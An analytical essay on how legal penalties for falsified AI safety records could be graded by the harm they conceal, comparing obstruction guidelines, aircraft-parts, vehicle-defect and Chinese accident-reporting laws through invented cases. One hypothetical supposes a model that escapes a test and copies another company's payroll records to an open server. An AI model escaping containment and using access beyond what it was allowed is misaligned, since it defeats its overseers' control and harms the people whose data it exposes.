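The usual argument for graded penalties comes from Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). He observed that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief might as well take $5,000. A higher penalty for a worse offence gives someone who will break the law anyway a reason to commit the lesser one, which economists call marginal deterrence. It works only if the expected penalty rises at least as fast as the expected gain as the offence gets bigger.

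A flat penalty can deter a developer from hiding some results but be too small to deter it from hiding more serious ones. Suppose any false safety statement carries a $500 million penalty, and the developer has a 30% chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty is $150 million, which deters the developer from hiding a hacking result that would cause a delay costing $100 million, but not a biological result that would cause a delay costing $1 billion. If a court treats the whole report as one violation, a company that has already decided to falsify the hacking result could also falsify the biological result in the same report without increasing the penalty.

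The comparison with a thief is imperfect, because a thief chooses how much to steal and a developer doesn't choose how dangerous its model turns out to be. It learns about the danger and then decides whether to hide it. A graded penalty therefore can't lead it to hide a minor danger instead of a grave one, but it can still affect how much the developer hides and for how long. If a company has understated its model's hacking score and then learns that customers are using the model to attack hospitals, a penalty that rises with the danger gives it a new reason to confess, while a flat penalty doesn't.

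Stigler also expected the state to pursue serious offenders more tenaciously, which raises their chance of being caught. An agency can therefore do part of the grading by spending more of its budget on serious cases, without any change in the statute.

### Four measures of gravity

"The harm concealed" can mean at least four things:

- harm that occurred, which is the injury or loss that the record hid or that followed from the lie;
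- preventable harm, which is the part of that injury or loss that a truthful report would have prevented;
- concealed risk, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, whether or not anything happened;
- the evaded duty, which is the safeguard or legal obligation that the truth would have triggered.

The harm a lie conceals can differ from the harm an honest report could have prevented. Cruise's false report hid a severe injury, but the injury had already happened, so an honest report could not have prevented it.

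Concealed risk also has to be measured against a baseline, the risk that would have remained after an honest report. If a model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident and an honest report would have reduced the chance to 2%, the lie added three percentage points. Penalizing the company for all five would punish it partly for building a risky model, which may have been legal.

### The guideline for obstruction

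Section 1519, the federal law against falsifying records to obstruct an investigation, has a single maximum of 20 years in prison, whatever the record concealed. Federal judges grade the penalty at sentencing, when they consult guidelines that give each offence a level and each level a recommended range. They can depart from the range but must calculate it first.

Obstruction starts at level 14. Justia's *Offenses Involving the Administration of Justice*, which reproduces the guideline as it stood in 2005, lists increases that still apply, including two levels for destroying or altering an especially important record and three for substantially interfering with the administration of justice. The table gives the ranges for a defendant with little or no criminal record. The fines come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which apply to offences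 committed from November 1, 2026, unless Congress blocked them.

| Conduct | Level | Prison | Fine for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic obstruction | 14 | 15–21 months | $10,000–$100,000 |
| Altering an especially important record | 16 | 21–27 months | $15,000–$150,000 |
| Altering such a record and substantially interfering with justice | 19 | 30–37 months | $15,000–$150,000 |
| Concealing a very serious crime | 30 | 97–121 months | $40,000–$400,000 |

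The last row depends on a cross-reference. If the defendant obstructed the investigation or prosecution of a crime, the judge applies the guideline for accessories, people who help a criminal afterwards, if it gives a higher level. According to *Accessory After the Fact* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2013), an accessory's level is six below that of the underlying crime, with a minimum of 4 and a general maximum of 30. Destroying evidence of a level 28 crime therefore counts as level 22, or 41 to 51 months. The cross-reference is meant to raise the sentence when the obstruction concerns a particularly serious offence (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2013).

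Prosecutors don't have to prove the underlying crime. In *United States v. Arias* (2001), quoted by Alexi, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that obstruction is more wrongful when more is at stake in the investigation, whether or not anyone turns out to be guilty. In a drug case published by FindLaw, an appeals court held that the quantities of drugs involved could affect the sentences of people who had obstructed justice, even if they didn't know the specific quantities.

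The cross-reference is based on the seriousness of a crime, though, and a dangerous model is not a crime. Suppose an executive deletes logs showing that a terrorist used a model to work on a biological weapon. The terrorist's offence could be level 42, which would put the executive at the maximum of 30. If the executive instead deletes a test result showing that the model could help such a person, there may be no underlying crime, and the level stays at 14 or 16. The recommended sentence falls from at least eight years to about two, even if deleting the test result endangered far more people.

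The increase for interfering with justice has limits too. In the 2022 case of Seefried, a January 6 rioter, a judge held that Congress's certification of an election was not part of the "administration of justice" (FindLaw). The ruling put Seefried at offense level 14 instead of 25, with a recommended sentence of 15 to 21 months instead of 57 to 71. A developer that deceived officials during a voluntary model test could argue that the test was not part of the administration of justice either. The argument would be weaker if the developer had deceived the FBI.

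A false statement to an agency usually falls under the fraud guideline, which starts at offense level 6 and rises with the amount victims lost or the defendant intended them to lose. Under the 2026 amendments, the increase ranges from zero for a loss of $9,000 or less to 30 levels for a loss above $750 million. Fraud involving a conscious or reckless risk of death or serious injury gets at least level 14. This rule accounts for concealed risk only crudely, because it treats a risk to one person the same as a risk to a million.

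The guidelines contain a formula for calculating a company's fine from the offence level. It covers fraud but not obstruction, so a judge who fines a company under section 1519 for falsifying a log has no comparable formula to follow.

### A rule that nobody used

Federal pollution guidelines used to grade false records more directly. If a company falsified a record to conceal an environmental offence, the judge used the offence level for the pollution itself. The commission's 2026 amendments delete this rule from both guidelines that contained it. The commission had reviewed 298 provisions that adjust offence levels and found 26, including these two, that judges had not applied in five fiscal years and had applied rarely or never over 25 years.

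The rule's failure may not count against grading AI penalties the same way. A likely explanation is that prosecutors who could prove the pollution charged the company with polluting, so the rule added nothing. That would not apply to AI, because training or releasing a dangerous model is often legal, and the false record may be the only offence available.

Similar rules still apply to firearms dealers and explosives licensees. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) sets offence level 6 for some record-keeping offences by firearms dealers but raises it to the level of any firearms offence that the false record was meant to conceal.

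The amended pollution guideline for toxic substances also keeps a two-level reduction for defendants who neither knew nor had reason to believe that the bad record would significantly increase the chance of environmental harm. An AI law could borrow this rule almost unchanged. The reduction would then apply to an engineer who backdated a routine form but not to one who hid a failed safeguard.

### Aircraft parts

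The aircraft-parts law, section 38 of Title 18, grades lies mainly by what happened afterwards. It applies to people who falsify or conceal material facts about a part, and Justia notes that they must act "knowingly and with the intent to defraud". GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out these maximum penalties:

| Result | Prison | Company's fine |
|---|---|---|
| None of the results below | 10 years | $10 million |
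| The lie concerned the part's aviation quality and someone installed it | 15 years | $10 million |
| The part failed and caused serious injury | 20 years | $20 million |
| The part failed and caused a death | Life | $20 million |

The 15-year maximum applies once a bad part is installed in an aircraft, even if no accident follows. Congress used installation as a simple sign of risk, since a bad part still in a warehouse endangers nobody. The equivalent for AI would be releasing a model after lying about its safety test.

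The two highest maximum penalties apply only if the part did not work as represented and so was the "proximate cause" of a failure that hurt someone. If a supplier faked a strength certificate for a bolt and the aircraft crashed because of ice on its wings, the deaths would not raise the supplier's maximum penalty.

The company's fine barely depends on the harm. The maximum is $20 million whether a part kills 300 people or injures a mechanic, unless prosecutors use the general rule that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss. Stigler's problem therefore recurs for the most serious harms.

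### Vehicle defects and a chance to correct

Congress passed section 30170 of Title 49 in 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers killed many people. It applies to anyone who breaks the general false-statements law in reports that vehicle-safety rules require, with the specific intent of misleading the Transportation Department about a defect that has caused death or serious injury. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years, compared with the usual five.

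Prosecutors must show that the defect injured someone, but they don't have to show that the lie did, so the injury may have happened before the company lied. This rule makes a case easier to prove than the most serious aircraft-parts cases, but it doesn't cover lies about defects that haven't yet hurt anyone, even when an honest report would do the most good.

Under the law's safe harbour, people escape this criminal penalty if they correct the false or missing report within a reasonable time and did not know, when they broke the law, that doing so would result in an accident causing death or serious injury. The department's regulations set that time at 30 days from the false report, or from the date a missing report was due.

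A fixed deadline suits AI safety reports because a correction is more useful while customers can still act on it. But if the law excused deliberate lies corrected within 30 days, a developer could publish a false score, profit from the launch and correct the figure on day 29. A law for AI should therefore make the company give up whatever it earned in the meantime. The vehicle law also lets prosecutors act only if the Secretary of Transportation asks them to. That would be a poor rule to copy if the agency making the request had its own reasons to avoid embarrassment.

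### The deaths that a report would have prevented

Article 139-1 of China's Criminal Law comes closest to basing the penalty on preventable harm. It punishes people who have a duty to report a safety accident and who fail to report it or lie about it, if this delays the rescue and the circumstances are serious. The sentence is up to three years in prison, or three to seven years in especially serious circumstances.

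A 2015 interpretation by China's highest court and top prosecutors sets the thresholds. Circumstances are serious if failing to report an accident, or lying about it, leads to at least one more death, three more serious injuries or 1 million yuan more in direct losses. They are especially serious if it leads to at least three more deaths, ten more serious injuries or 5 million yuan more in direct losses. Circumstances can also be serious if a person prevents an effective rescue by destroying records or computer data about the accident.

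A mine manager who hides an explosion that instantly killed 20 people may therefore be less guilty under this article than one who hides a collapse while three trapped miners could still be saved. This makes sense for a rule about concealment, because other laws can punish the manager for the explosion. However, the article was written for physical accidents, and a court probably would not apply it to an AI model that copied someone's data. It also does not cover a falsified test, since no accident has happened and nobody needs rescuing.

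### Two lies compared

In this invented example, a developer's safety framework requires it to add safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 50 on a test of biological-weapons assistance. One model scores 62, but an executive changes the score to 48, and the developer sells the model without the safeguards for 60 days before an employee exposes the lie. Nobody has misused the model. Experts estimate that the chance of an attack during those 60 days was 1 in 1,000, that the safeguards would have cut it to 1 in 10,000, and that an attack would have killed 10,000 people on average.

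The lie therefore added a 0.09% chance of 10,000 deaths, or nine expected deaths. At $13 million per life, roughly the value US transport officials use to judge safety rules, the expected harm from the concealed risk was $117 million.

A second developer's model escapes from a test and copies another company's payroll records, which cover 200,000 people, to an unprotected server. In its incident report, the developer tells a federal agency that the model reached the company's network but not that it copied the records. The truth emerges 40 days later. By then thieves have used the records to steal $5 million. They took $1 million before the report was due, and a prompt warning would have prevented the theft of $3 million of the remaining $4 million.

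When the developer filed its report, an expert would have predicted that 3% of the 200,000 people would lose $2,000 each without a warning, and 1% with one. The omission therefore added 4,000 expected losses of $2,000 each, so the concealed risk was $8 million.

| Measure | False biological score | Omitted data access |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | None | $5 million |
| Preventable harm | None | $3 million |
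| Concealed risk | $117 million | $8 million |
| Evaded duty | Adding safeguards before release | Disclosing the copied records so that people could protect themselves |

The omitted data access is worse by either measure of actual harm, but the biological lie is almost 15 times worse by concealed risk. The biological lie is also worse by the duty evaded, since stopping a release is more drastic than sending a warning.

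Existing laws would rank the two lies just as inconsistently. A law modelled on the aircraft-parts statute would set a 15-year maximum for the biological lie, because the company released the model, and would probably treat the data case no more harshly, because nobody was physically hurt. The vehicle-defect approach would give neither lie its higher maximum. The Chinese thresholds would put the data case in the top category, since $3 million is about 21 million yuan, and leave out the biological lie. The American obstruction guideline might well give both executives level 14 or 16.

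Concealed risk is the best of these measures in principle, because it reflects the risk the executive imposed on other people at the time of the lie. But it can produce too small a penalty. If the concealed risk is valued at $117 million and the chance of being caught is 30%, the penalty is $390 million, far below the $3.33 billion needed to deter a lie that avoids $1 billion in lost profit. Grading should therefore only raise the penalty above the minimum needed for deterrence.

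Counting only money also has a weakness. The company could claim that releasing the model was good for society because the lost profit of $1 billion is much larger than the $117 million of concealed risk. But lost profit is a poor measure of what society loses, because customers could have bought another model or waited. The people exposed to the attack also had no share in the profit. Most importantly, the company could have made this argument openly to its customers or a regulator, but it lied to avoid doing so. The evaded duty is the only one of the four measures that accounts for this.

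### Luck

Suppose two developers falsify their scores on the same biological evaluation. Nobody misuses the first model, but a customer uses the second in an attack that kills 40 people. Under a law like the aircraft-parts statute, the first developer's executive would face 15 years in prison and the second's would face life, although they made the same choice with the same information.

Criminal sentences often depend on this kind of luck. Murder usually carries a longer sentence than attempted murder, even if the only difference is that the gun jammed. Victims' families have a strong claim to a sentence that reflects the death, and prosecutors can prove a death much more easily than the probability of one.

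Punishing a lie only when it causes harm is a poor deterrent if the harm is a rare disaster. If a lie is worth $1 billion to a company and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to an attack, the fine has to be at least $1 trillion to deter it, even if conviction after an attack is certain. Few companies could pay that, and an attack might make it impossible to collect. A penalty for the lie itself, owed whether or not an attack follows, can be a thousand times smaller.

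### Risks that nobody can measure

The $117 million figure looks precise only because the example supplied the probabilities. If the experts' estimates of the chance of an attack were off by a factor of ten, the concealed risk could be as low as $11.7 million or as high as $1.17 billion. Real experts could easily disagree by more than that, since nobody has good statistics on attacks with AI-designed weapons and each side would hire experts whose estimates helped its case.

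Hindsight makes the problem worse. Jurors will tend to think an attack was likely if they know it happened, and to dismiss the danger if they know it didn't. The company's own forecasts would be the best evidence of what it knew, but a law that relied on them would discourage companies from making any.

Bad estimates would also weaken deterrence because, as Stigler noticed, convicting innocent people reduces the advantage of obeying the law. A careful developer gains less from reporting honestly if a court could misjudge its report and impose a $1 billion penalty.

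Courts may be unable to say whether the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they can often decide whether the true score was above 50, the threshold that triggered the duty. If the threshold was sensible, crossing it is decent evidence of higher risk. Courts can therefore use the evaded duty as a proxy for the concealed risk when nobody can calculate that risk directly.

### What the truth would have changed

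To measure preventable harm, a court has to imagine what would have happened if the developer had told the truth. In the data case, the payroll company might have warned its employees the same day, or it might have waited a month while its lawyers argued about the wording.

The usual civil standard of proof works poorly when it is uncertain whether an honest report would have prevented a loss. If there was a 40% chance that it would have prevented a $4 million loss, the government has not shown that prevention was more likely than not, so the preventable harm counts as zero. At 60%, it counts as the full $4 million. Multiplying the loss by the chance of preventing it would be fairer, giving $1.6 million at 40% and $2.4 million at 60%. A civil law could also make the developer prove that an honest report would have changed nothing, because the developer's lie created the uncertainty.

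Criminal courts have less freedom. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a law that increases a drug dealer's sentence if "death results". The victim had taken several drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the dealer's heroin. The court held that contributing to the death was not enough. If an AI law used the same words, prosecutors would generally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the death would not have happened without the offence. If the death came from an attack carried out with the developer's model, the defendant could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a different one.

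In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction, must be found by a jury beyond reasonable doubt. It extended this rule to criminal fines in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), where a judge had calculated a gas company's maximum fine by assuming 762 days of illegal mercury storage, although the jury had not decided the number of days. A criminal law that set a higher maximum for lies concealing "more than ten expected deaths" would therefore require 12 jurors to be almost certain about the number of expected deaths, which is a guess. Jurors could be that certain about the falsification itself, such as whether someone changed a figure from 62 to 48.

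### Fair notice and excessive fines

People are entitled to know roughly what penalty they risk. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was, which the court found too vague. It distinguished laws under which judges assess the risk of what a defendant actually did. A penalty for falsifying AI safety records should therefore depend on the particular model and false record, because one based on how dangerous such lies typically are would invite the same objection.

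The US Constitution does not automatically bar punishing a company for harm that never happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), a fraud case about oil and gas rights, the US Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award even though the victim had lost only $19,000. The main opinion considered how much the victim could have lost if the scheme had succeeded.

Grading can also help a large penalty survive a constitutional challenge. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to report that he was taking $357,144 out of the country. The money was legal, and the Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine, partly because the government had lost only information. A developer might argue that a false safety score also deprived the government only of information, though the Court has not decided whether the protection against excessive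 fines covers companies. The government's best reply would be that the missing information was very important, and a law that required the government to show this would put the evidence on the record.

### Fixed tiers or individual estimates

A legislature could avoid most disputes about probability by dividing false records into fixed severity tiers. One workable scheme would ask what the true record would have required the developer to do:

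- Tier 1: nothing beyond recording the fact, as when someone changes a score from 83 to 82.
- Tier 2: telling a regulator or the people affected, as in the payroll case.
- Tier 3: adding safeguards or delaying a release, as when someone changes a hacking score from 57 to 47.
- Tier 4: taking the same steps against a danger that the law lists as capable of mass killing, as in the biological case.

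With fixed tiers, the court doesn't have to estimate the probability of an attack, and the developer can look up its maximum penalty before deciding whether to lie. The court still has to establish what the model really scored and who knew about the change, and the test may not have measured anything important.

Tiers also recreate Stigler's problem on a smaller scale, because the maximum penalty is the same throughout each tier. Hiding a biological score of 51 would carry the same maximum as hiding a 99, but a one-point difference at the threshold could move a company up two tiers. More tiers would shrink these jumps but bring back the arguments about measurement.

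Estimating the probability of harm in each case can avoid a penalty that doesn't fit the facts. A judge could recognise that a model with a score of 51 already had strong safeguards, or that one with a score of 49 was unusually easy to steal. But the probability and the likely penalty would both remain uncertain until the end of the case. The richer side could also afford more experts, and in a case against a frontier developer, that side may be the developer.

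The most practical approach is to let the tier set the maximum penalty and the judge choose an amount below it. Proof of actual harm would raise the penalty, and a quick correction would lower it. SB 53 already makes a penalty depend on "the severity of the violation", but it doesn't define severity, and its $1 million cap leaves little room to distinguish a dangerous lie from a trivial one.

The law should define the top tier itself. If the tier depended only on each company's safety framework, a developer could lower its exposure by setting high or vague thresholds. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would be a reasonable starting point because it lists specific dangers, but a legislature should first extend it to cover expert help with hacking.

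No published proposal appears to grade penalties for false AI safety records by the harm they conceal. The closest may be law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a disaster too large to insure. The damages would reflect the disaster that was risked. This measures something close to concealed risk, but it requires a victim who can sue, so it would not apply to the lie about biological risk in the example.

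Nuclear operators can be liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI developers should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their models. American nuclear law also illustrates a risk in designing penalty tiers. It caps liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry, which, as Kierans and colleagues point out, does nothing to limit the actual damage. Once liability reaches the cap, the operator owes no more compensation for any further harm.
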